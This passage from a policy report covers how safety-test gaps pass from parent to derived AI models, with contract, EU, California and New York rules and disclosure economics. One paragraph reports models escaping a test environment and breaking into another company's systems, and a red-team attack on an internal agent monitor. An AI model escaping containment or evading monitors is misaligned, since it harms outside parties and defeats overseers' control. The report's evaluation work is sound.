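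Even when publishers name the parent, other information tends to get lost. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million Hugging Face models, found that model cards became shorter from parent to child and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. It also found that licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, often in breach of the parent's licence. The study didn't track safety results specifically, but a detailed account of skipped tests is unlikely to be kept when the whole card gets shorter.

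Some terms are hard to pass on because the parent model's card doesn't mention them. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, but neither the models' cards nor their licences refer to it. DeepSeek's distilled models come with both an MIT licence and the licence of the base model that DeepSeek further trained. Someone who copies only the first line of the licence section would leave out the base model's licence.

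### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Companies can also release a commercial product without naming its parent model. On 19 March 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its programming tool, Cursor. The company said it had made the model by further training a base model but didn't say which one. The base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

People noticed the omission almost immediately, although accounts differ on who found it. In a letter to Anysphere, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) credit an independent developer who spotted a model identifier in Cursor's API traffic within hours. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Kimi employees investigated. The discovery depended on either a leftover label or people who knew the parent model well.

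Both companies confirmed the link. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation" and added that Cursor accessed it through an authorised commercial partnership. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. The problem was therefore disclosure to customers rather than unauthorised use.

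Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later named the base model and explained the choice. The team had compared candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and kept track of changes to a file. The report did not list safety as a criterion. Its evaluation sections cover programming ability and behavior such as following instructions and avoiding unwanted edits, but not refusals or misuse. Cursor may have tested for refusals and misuse without publishing the results.

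Knowing the parent model would have helped customers, but they would also have needed its record and new tests of the child. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's further training raised the score on the company's own coding benchmark from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Because programming and hacking skills overlap, any earlier test of Kimi's hacking ability could be badly out of date for Composer 2.

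Composer 2's lineage may go back further than Kimi K2.5. The committees' letter cites disclosures in which American AI companies accuse Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with American models for distillation. If the accusation is correct, some of Composer 2's behaviour could have come from a model that neither Cursor nor Moonshot has named. The letter doesn't show which exchanges, if any, Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

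The committees also asked Anysphere for every security audit, red-team evaluation and check for hidden behaviours that anyone had carried out on its Chinese base models. If there were none, the company had to explain why. In effect, the committees were requesting an omission record six weeks after the launch.

In November, the committees' report found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models was "hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models (Faisal (2026), *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). The successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its additional training data as undisclosed.

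### Testing for an undeclared parent

A recipient who has the weights of both a modified model (the child) and its declared parent can compare them. Grác and Ukrop suggest first checking that the child accepts inputs in the same format as the parent, then comparing the layers. Fine-tuning should change the later layers most, so large differences in the early ones are a warning sign. Grác and Ukrop give no error rates for these checks, and a heavily retrained model might look suspicious even if its declared parent is correct.

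Formal tests rely on the fact that developers normally begin training with random weights, so two models that began separately should resemble each other no more than chance allows. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues calculated the probability of a given resemblance between two unrelated models. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The exact probabilities depend on assumptions about how the developers trained the models. A second version of the test works without those assumptions and resists attempts to disguise the weights, but gives a less precise measure of certainty.

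Customers of a product such as Cursor can't see the model's weights, so they have to check its origin by comparing its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and a group of unrelated models. If the child's answers match the suspected parent's significantly more often than they match the unrelated models', the test reports that one derives from the other.

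In trials with more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches the method reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the matches if a buyer tested many models unrelated to the suspected parent. The largest models in the trials had 4 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K2.5, so the error rates may not apply to products like Composer 2.

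Distillation is harder to detect. If the student model started from its own random weights, comparing its weights with the teacher's will show no connection, however much it learned from the teacher. Similar answers might reveal the connection, but two models could also answer alike because their developers used the same public data.

### What a modified model's record can keep

A cautious rule is that gaps pass from parent to child automatically and good test results don't. The person who modifies a model would apply it to each kind of entry:

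| Entry in the parent's record | What the child's record can say |
|---|---|
| How the developer trained the parent | The same, if the child still uses the parent's weights, plus any new training data. After a merge, it must be true of every parent |
| Test results | "Done on the parent", with the parent's hash. The status for the child is "not done" until someone repeats the test |
| Filters and monitoring | The same only if the child's users actually have them |
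| Steps that were skipped, shortened or unknown | The same, until someone completes the step on the child |

The rule for test results can have an exception if the person who compresses a model gives the original and the copy the same prompts and finds no meaningful difference in refusals. They can then reasonably cite the original's refusal results as well. Kaya treated two versions as equivalent if the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Comparing individual answers would be misleading, because even lightly compressed copies with the same overall refusal rate gave a different verdict on 3–10% of prompts. The comparison would not cover other behaviour, such as deception.

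Many small developers couldn't follow the rule strictly. The supplier of the employment-law model can't hire ten outside testers for six weeks, let alone after every update. If it must either run the full set of tests or publish an embarrassing list of gaps, it may publish no record at all.

Small teams can do some of the necessary work. Kaya ran the quantisation study alone and labelled 800 answers by hand, and three people at Purdue University organised the multilingual one. A small company could compare its version with the parent on a few hundred harmful requests in each language it serves, and on some harmless ones to check that the model hasn't become too cautious. It could prioritise dangers that only the parent's refusals had controlled. Kadadekar also devised a quick screen based on how a model words its refusals. The screen flagged all ten dangerous copies for full testing and cleared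 about two-thirds of the rest, but Kadadekar had tuned it on those same copies, so it needs checking on others.

The original developer could reduce the cost further by publishing its prompts, its scoring rules and the parent model's answers, where that is safe. It could also run the more sensitive tests itself for companies that build on its model. A hosting site could test the most popular compressed copies once for everyone who downloads them.

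The supplier would still have to skip some steps. For outside testing, its entry could read: "We skipped this step for this version. Outsiders attacked RC3, an earlier version of the parent, for one week. We cannot afford to repeat it."

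## What contracts and laws oblige a developer to pass on

A developer doesn't have to record which safety steps it skipped unless a contract or a law requires it. A buyer with money to spend can often get such a record by refusing to sign until the seller answers its questions. Laws in the EU, California and New York require some developers to document their safety work, but most of that information goes to regulators or the public rather than to the model's next holder.

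### Buying a model

A company buying a model, or buying the firm that owns it, normally begins with due diligence, an investigation of what it is buying. It sends the seller questions and document requests, and the seller puts the documents in a shared folder. Tarn's buyer might request every version of the test plan, the test logs and the approval records. But the buyer has to know what to request, because in many legal systems a seller must not lie but has no general duty to volunteer bad news.

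A warranty is a statement of fact in the contract that the seller promises is true. If it is false, the buyer can claim compensation, and can often withdraw if they find out before completing the purchase. Sellers protect themselves by listing exceptions in a disclosure schedule, which British lawyers call a disclosure letter. The buyer generally can't claim later for a problem that the seller listed properly.

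Suppose the buyer's lawyers ask Tarn's developer to promise that it completed every planned safety step. The developer knows it did not complete three of them. It can refuse, which would alert the buyer, or make the promise anyway and risk a claim. The safest choice is to list the three steps in a schedule, which then serves as an omission record.

How much a seller must disclose depends on the contract's wording. Contracts often include a warranty that the company has complied with all applicable laws, but this would not reveal which of Tarn's eight steps were skipped if no law required them. A promise limited to what the seller "is aware of" could be true even if the data was never filtered, because nobody at the company knows whether the filter ran. A promise without that limit would push the seller to list the filtering as unknown.

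These clauses, written for Tarn, show what a buyer could ask for:

| Clause | Possible wording | Use to Tarn's buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | "The Seller completed every step in the Safety Plan, in full and on the Released Version, except as listed in Schedule 4." | The developer has to list the three incomplete steps |
| Records | "The Seller will deliver every version of the Safety Plan, with all test logs and approvals." | The buyer can see whether anyone removed a step from the plan |
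| Completion | "The Seller will finish the outside testing by 31 July and deliver the report, whatever the result." | The buyer gets the five missing weeks of testing |
| Indemnity | "The Seller will compensate the Buyer for losses caused by the items in Schedule 4." | The buyer has cover for gaps it already knows about |
| Correction | "The Seller will report any error in Schedule 4 within five days of finding it." | The buyer hears about recovered backup logs |

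When a seller discloses a skipped safety step, the risk passes to the buyer unless the seller also gives an indemnity. A buyer that can't get an indemnity should ask for a lower price.

Contracts usually set a deadline and a maximum amount for warranty claims, and the buyer has to prove its loss. Some sellers also try to treat everything in the shared folder as disclosed. Buyers should resist this, because a record of a shortened test is easy to miss among 10,000 files, just as the Nimrod project team missed open hazards it had in writing.

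There is little public evidence of how sellers and buyers of AI models handle records of skipped safety steps. SpaceX acquired the Composer models when it bought Cursor in August 2026, but no schedule listing their skipped or completed safety tests appears to be public. This is unsurprising, because even a listed US company that has to file its purchase agreement with the securities regulator can usually leave out the schedules. The lack of public examples therefore doesn't show how often, if ever, buyers demand such lists.

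### Licences and public purchasing

Most people who receive a model can't negotiate the terms. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 provide the model "as is", with no warranty, so someone who downloads Tarn under one of them gets no contractual promise about any test. A large commercial licensee can ask for the same clauses a buyer would. It also needs a clause requiring the developer to keep reporting problems, since the developer will keep learning about the model after the licence begins.

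Governments buy enough software to set their own terms. The EU has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI systems, updated in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version makes many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and technical documentation, contractual obligations to the buyer. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in December 2025 to obtain certain documents when they buy language models, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. A card can meet that requirement without listing skipped tests, so an agency that wanted a record of skipped steps would have to add it to the contract.

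### What the EU requires for authorities and for companies

The EU's AI Act gives some companies a right to information without having to negotiate for it. Developers of general-purpose models, whom the Act calls providers, must supply this information. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer has further duties.

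Article 53 of the Act requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. They must give the first, on request, to the Commission's AI Office, or to national authorities through that office. The second goes to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The table compares the minimum contents of each set. The authorities' list comes from Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, and the companies' list comes from the European Commission's *Annex XII*.

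| Item | Authorities (Annex XI) | Companies building on the model (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, licence, release date and distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Input and output formats | Yes | Yes, with maximum sizes |
| Tools and instructions for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software; software versions | No | Yes, where applicable |
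| Training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Training, testing and validation data | Type, origin, curation, amount, selection, and checks for bias and unsuitable sources | Type, origin and curation |
| Computing power, training time and energy use | Yes | No |
| Evaluation methods and results | Systemic-risk models only | No |
| Adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning | Systemic-risk models only, where applicable | No |
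| How the system's software components fit together | Systemic-risk models only, where applicable | No |

In the annexes, evaluation results therefore appear only in the list for authorities, and only for the most capable models. The main text of the Act is broader. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every developer's file for authorities must include the model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation", with Annex XI as a minimum. The file for companies must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A company could reasonably argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing which dangers nobody tested. But a developer could answer that it has supplied everything in Annex XII, and the outcome would then depend on how a regulator or court interprets "a good understanding".

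Data curation is the one item in both lists that could cover a training safeguard, such as filtering out hazardous biology.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Commission's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, includes a form for these documents. Ticks beside each entry in the *Model Documentation Form* show whether it is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the companies that build on the model. Developers give these companies their entries without being asked, but give the AI Office and national authorities theirs only when the AI Office requests them.

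Several entries that would help a new holder have no tick in the third column:

- The file's hash or other proof of authenticity goes only to authorities, so a company can't use the form to confirm that it has the model described.
- The description of the training process, which could mention refusal training, goes only to authorities. So does the developer's explanation of its main design choices.
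- Companies receive a general description of data curation, but the form's example of filtering is removing advertisements. Checks for illegal or otherwise unsuitable data go to authorities.
- Information about models used to generate synthetic training data also goes to authorities, so a company might never learn of a teacher model.

All three recipients get the "model dependencies" entry, where a developer names any general-purpose model it modified to make the new model. They would therefore learn of a declared parent model such as Kimi K2.5.

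The form has no entry for evaluation results. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) leaves the extra documents on systemic-risk models to a separate safety chapter. However, developers who have signed the code must, on request, give companies any additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days and subject to protection for trade secrets. They must also keep old versions of their documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market.

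A company should ask the developer specific questions, such as "Did anyone outside your company attack this version, for how long, and did you plan a longer test?" This is much harder to answer without revealing an omission than "Please send your safety information", which a developer can answer with a link to the model card. If the developer refuses to answer, the company can at least record the answer as "withheld".

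### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts the developers of many open-weight models from producing either set of documents. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

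In guidelines adopted in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) defined the conditions for the exemption more narrowly than many developers define "open". A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. A developer can't use the exemption if it charges for access, but it can sell optional support. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses. The published information on use must cover at least the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations.

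Suppose Tarn's developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Tarn's 30 billion weights would have required about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is enough to make Tarn a general-purpose model, but it is well below the level for systemic risk. The developer must therefore supply documentation to the medical software firm that builds on Tarn if it charges that firm for a licence, but not if Tarn's licence is free and open-source.

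The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and innovation, and publishing the weights and architecture already provides a high level of transparency. The second reason is weak for safety steps, since weights don't show which tests took place. The Commission still requires a summary of the training data because, it notes, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about what a developer trained on. The same reasoning would support requiring a short statement about testing.

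### When someone modifies a model

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model, with its own duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this applies only to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

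Few modifications come close to the threshold, which for Tarn would be 6 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning all of Tarn's weights on 20 million tokens of employment law would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁸, less than a hundred-thousandth of that. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model or a third of 10²³ for others.

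Composer 2 is probably an exception. If a quarter of its total computing power went into Kimi K2.5, as a Cursor executive said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Kimi K2.5's, or nine times the threshold. On those figures, Anysphere would count as the provider of a new model in the EU. It would have to document only its own modification, including any new training data. Ordinary programmers who use Cursor would have no right to the file meant for companies that build the model into their own AI systems.

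Computing power is a convenient measure but a poor guide to safety. Cao and colleagues weakened refusals with small amounts of harmless fine-tuning, and merging models takes hardly any computation. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a modification using little computing power had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. For now, someone who makes a small but damaging modification can reasonably assume that these duties don't apply.

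When the original developer fine-tunes its own model later, however, that work belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes. The developer has to update its existing documentation instead.

### Enforcement in Europe

The duties began on 2 August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before the duties began.

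An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, also changed the Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The Commission's updated text of Article 53 shows no changes to the documentation duties.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on models. A company can use this channel to complain if a developer ignores its question, although the answer it wants may fall outside Annex XII.

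### California and New York

SB 53, the Californian law at the centre of the GPT-6 Astra dispute, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the act requires essentially the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

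Both laws cover "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Tarn would fall below that threshold by a factor of more than 50. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a modification is substantial, so the developer largely sets that test itself.

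The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires every frontier developer to include basic facts in the report, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and "other steps taken" to follow the framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

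The report covers what the developer did, so a reader can find a missing step only by comparing the report with a precisely worded framework. A large developer also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about following its framework. If the developer committed to six weeks of outside testing in its framework, did only one week and reported full compliance, it could break that rule. A report that mentioned only "outside testing" would be harder to challenge.

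The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it that June, would have helped more. It prohibited knowingly making materially misleading "omissions" as well as statements. It also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. Neither provision is in the final text. The final law requires developers who redact a published document to describe and justify the redaction where they safely can, and to keep the full information for five years. But a developer can't redact the result of a test it never ran, so this rule doesn't reveal skipped steps.

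Only the state can enforce the New York law, through fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Someone who received a model with a misleading report can't sue under the law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* describes a new enforcement team.

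### New York's transfer clause

Under the June 2025 bill, if someone transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient would have become the "large developer" and taken on the bill's duties. A buyer would have needed the seller's test records to meet those duties, and so would have had a strong reason to demand the records before paying.

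Lawyers disagreed about whom this clause covered. It directly followed an exemption for universities doing academic research. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* described it under the heading of that exemption, and the National Law Review treated it as a limit on universities that transfer their rights to companies. Its position may show that legislators were mainly thinking of universities, but it applied to any "person", which the bill defined to include corporations and partnerships, so a sale between two companies would have counted.

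The 2026 amendments repealed the whole article that contained the clause and replaced it with one that has no equivalent clause. A "frontier developer" is now a person who trained a frontier model, or began training it, using the required computing power. Buying only the finished weights does not meet this definition. If a company buys the whole firm instead, the firm remains the same legal person and keeps its duties. The definition is less clear about a buyer that fine-tunes the weights, because the computing power counted for a model includes both its original training and later modifications.

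Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years, or sooner if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The statement identifies the developer, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. It has no section for safety tests, so a transfer could lead to a new filing without giving the recipient any information about the model.

The gap may extend to private sales of unreleased models. A developer must publish the transparency report when it "deploys" a model, and making the model available to someone mainly for further development doesn't count as deployment. A company could plausibly sell an unfinished frontier model to another developer without publishing a report.

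### Arguments over requiring more

In her signing memorandum, Governor Hochul objected that the original New York bill would have imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Vague duties are expensive because companies pay lawyers to interpret them. A duty to write an omission record is more specific, and a developer that has a test plan can write one cheaply. The developer would have to list the missing tests but not run them, which would cost far more.

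The greater risk for a developer may be legal. If it publishes "we skipped this test", an injured person's lawyer could quote that in court. In a sale, by contrast, listing the same gap protects the seller. This difference probably explains why a disclosure schedule can contain facts that no model card does. Legislators could create a similar incentive by punishing a concealed omission more heavily than a disclosed one. The Commission already says it may reduce fines for developers that carry out their commitments under the code.

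Developers also argue that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Both the EU and New York rules protect these, but an omission record can state whether a test took place without giving its details. A more serious worry is that attackers might use a public list of untested dangers to decide where to start. Developers could give such entries only to authorities and business customers under a duty of confidentiality, using columns like those in the EU form. This wouldn't work for open weights, because anyone can receive them.

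A legal duty to report skipped safety steps might lead open-source developers, many of them volunteers or small teams, to stop publishing. But people who download open weights need this information most, since they often have no contract and nobody to ask. A reasonable compromise would be to ask small developers for one line on each common safety step, accepting "not done" as an answer, without requiring any particular test. Hosting sites could add these questions to their upload forms without waiting for a law.

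New York could go further without new legislation. The RAISE Act allows the state's Department of Financial Services to consider additional reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The department could ask large developers to report any assessment in their framework that they did not complete.

### Who must tell whom

| Source of the duty | Who must tell | Who receives it | What they receive | When |
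|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract with a full warranty | Seller | Buyer | Exceptions to the seller's promises | Before signing, with any agreed updates |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Developer of a general-purpose model, unless exempt | AI Office, and national authorities through it | Technical documentation, with evaluation details for systemic-risk models | On request |
| AI Act, Annex XII | The same developer | Companies building AI systems on the model | Uses, technical details and data curation | From the model's release; signatories of the code normally answer further questions within 14 days |
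| SB 53 | Frontier developer | The public | Transparency report, with risk assessments from large developers | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developer | The public | The same kind of report | The same, from 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act disclosure statement | Large frontier developer | New York State | Identity, owners and contacts | Every two years, and after a transfer or material change |

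None of these laws requires a developer to list the safety steps it did not carry out. The closest official text is the Commission's guidance for developers that haven't signed the code of practice. These developers must show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the measures they took with those in the code. This analysis would reveal missing steps, but it is optional and would go to the AI Office rather than to anyone who receives the model.

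## What a recipient can find out when the record is silent

Where no law or contract requires an omission record, a model's documents may never mention a test the recipient cares about. The recipient can still run some tests itself and estimate how likely the developer is to have run that one. The estimate depends partly on why the developer has said nothing.

### Why developers stay silent

A written admission can end up in court. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer might conclude it is safer never to write such a report. Companies that accept voluntary scrutiny also take on legal and reputational risks that companies refusing it avoid.

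Companies also worry about what competitors could learn. A warning that a model can find serious security flaws helps people defend their systems, but rivals also learn from it that somebody has built such a model. Rivals can react quickly. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours concerned mathematics, not a safety warning, and Ding concedes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.

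Publishing some details of a safety test can help attackers or spoil the test. A full account of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it, and published questions can leak into the training data of later models. Anthropic left the details of unrepaired flaws out of its April warning and sent them through a confidential process.

Cost can also discourage developers from sharing internal documents. Charnock and colleagues point out that lawyers and other staff may first have to find the documents, check them for personal data and redact them. A large company can afford this, but a three-person team that has just published a fine-tuned model may not bother.

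Finally, the developer may no longer know what happened, especially if the staff involved have left. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes how gaps can arise without any plan to deceive. The people who write a list of changes know which changes they intended and leave out whatever they weren't paying attention to. Such gaps should be uneven but shouldn't consistently favour the developer, so inattention is a weak explanation if a developer's documents omit mostly unflattering facts.

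### When silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that buyers should assume the worst when a seller stays silent, provided that disclosure is free, buyers can verify it, and buyers know the seller has the information.

Suppose many developers each planned eight safety steps, and each developer is equally likely to have completed any number of them from zero to eight. Buyers pay more for a model when they believe its developer completed more steps.

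1. If every developer stays silent, buyers assume the average, which is four steps. A developer that completed five or more gains by proving it.
2. Buyers then know that a silent developer completed four steps or fewer, an average of two. Developers that completed three or four now gain by speaking up.
3. The remaining silent developers completed an average of one step, so a developer that completed two speaks up. Once it has, a developer that completed one does the same.
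4. Only developers that completed nothing are still silent, and buyers know it.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that this process can stop early if buyers can't tell whether the seller has the information at all. Suppose half of the developers have lost their logs and can't prove anything. Their average is still four steps, and buyers can't distinguish them from developers that are hiding a bad record. Developers that completed three steps or fewer now do best by staying quiet. They make up about 22% of all developers and completed 1.5 steps on average, so buyers' estimate for any silent developer is:

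(0.50 × 4 + 0.22 × 1.5) / (0.50 + 0.22) ≈ 3.2 steps

A developer that completed no steps gets credit for three, because some honest developers have lost their files. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) extends Dye's idea and also predicts partial disclosure.

AI models today are closer to Dye's case. Tarn's developer, for example, doesn't know whether anyone ran its data filter. But a developer that has promised to keep its records, or that writes them automatically during training, can't plausibly blame a lost file, so buyers should be more suspicious if it says nothing.

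Recipients may not be suspicious enough when a record leaves out a safety step. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could reveal information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and they predicted fairly accurately how receivers would react. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Recipients of AI models seldom get such feedback, since a skipped test may not lead to a visible failure for years, if ever.

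The theory also changes when disclosure can hurt whoever makes it. In Ding's model, a laboratory has proof that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. Warning raises the laboratory's payoff by b, because people can then defend themselves. The burden of reporting lowers the payoff by a random amount between 0 and C, and the laboratory loses a further K if a rival speeds up in response. If the rival does so with probability x, the laboratory warns the public with probability (b − Kx) / C. Suppose b = 5, C = 10 and x = 0.5, and K is 4 for a laboratory with a valuable lead and 2 for one without. The laboratory with the lead warns the public 30% of the time, and the other does so 40% of the time.

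In Ding's model, the more advanced laboratory stays silent more often. The model is theoretical, and it covers dangers a laboratory has found, not tests it has skipped. Still, it gives recipients a reason not to assume that a leading company's silence means it found no dangers.

### Confidential disclosure and protected records

A developer that won't publish a record may be willing to show it to a few people. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel with a smaller audience can sharply reduce how often a public warning prompts a rival to speed up. A business customer can offer a similar channel by signing a non-disclosure agreement before asking about skipped steps.

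Outside evaluators can find out more if the developer lets them work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and describe two early examples. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. They had planned two days, and even with six they couldn't query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more assessments.

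Evaluators with inside access can compare a company's documents with what its staff remember, so they have a better chance than anyone else of finding a step that nobody recorded. Recipients benefit only if the evaluators can publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to control the text of their reports and to state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. They also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses could persuade a nervous developer to take part, but recipients would then hear mainly about the assessments that went well.

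A non-disclosure agreement doesn't override a court order. Evaluators can promise to tell the developer about any legal demand and to ask the court to keep the material confidential, but the court may refuse.

Legislators could offer stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to federally listed safety organisations, and people who sue generally can't use those analyses as evidence. The Act doesn't extend this protection to the patient's medical record. A similar law for AI could protect a team's frank discussion of why it cut a test short, but not the test logs or the fact that the test was cut short. Without that limit, a developer could hide ordinary evidence by filing it with the protected analysis.

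### Estimating whether a step was done

A recipient can turn these considerations into a rough probability. Let p be the chance that developers of this kind carry out the step, and r the chance that they report it if they do. If the documents don't mention the step, the chance that the developer did it anyway is:

P(done given silence) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If developers planned a test for 1,000 models, with p = 0.7 and r = 0.9, they would run it on 700 and report it for 630. The other 370 models would have no report, although 70 of them had been tested. A model with no report would therefore have a 19% chance of having been tested. If r were only 0.3, 790 models would have no report and 490 of them would have been tested, which raises the chance to 62%.

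| Share of developers that do the step (p) | Most report it (r = 0.9) | Some report it (r = 0.3) | Hardly any report it (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 86% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 62% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 23% | 29% |

In the right-hand column, the answers are almost the same as p. Where developers seldom publish, a recipient learns very little when a particular developer hasn't. For example, SemiAnalysis could match only 3.6% of the Chinese releases it counted to a published safety result. If developers tested 70% of those releases, the chance that they tested an undocumented one is 69%. If they tested 30%, it is 27%. The result depends almost entirely on the starting guess, and nobody outside the companies has good evidence for that guess.

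A recipient in such an industry has no reason to single out one developer for its silence. But the recipient can't take comfort from the silence either, because knowing there is a 69% chance that somebody ran a test is much less useful than knowing the result.

The formula also assumes that developers report good and bad results equally often. Suppose that in the first example, 600 of the 700 tested models passed and 100 failed, and that developers reported 95% of the passes but only 60% of the failures. The overall reporting rate is still 90%. But of the 370 undocumented models, 30 passed, 40 failed and 300 were never given the test, so the chance that an undocumented model passed is only 8%.

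Recipients can make silence more informative by asking. A developer may have many innocent reasons to leave a test out of a model card, but it has fewer to ignore a customer's direct question. If 30% of developers that ran a test mention it in their card and 90% would confirm it when asked, a customer that gets no reply should lower its estimate of the probability that the test was run from 62% to below 19%, because the developer reported the test neither in the card nor when asked.

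### Testing a model after its release

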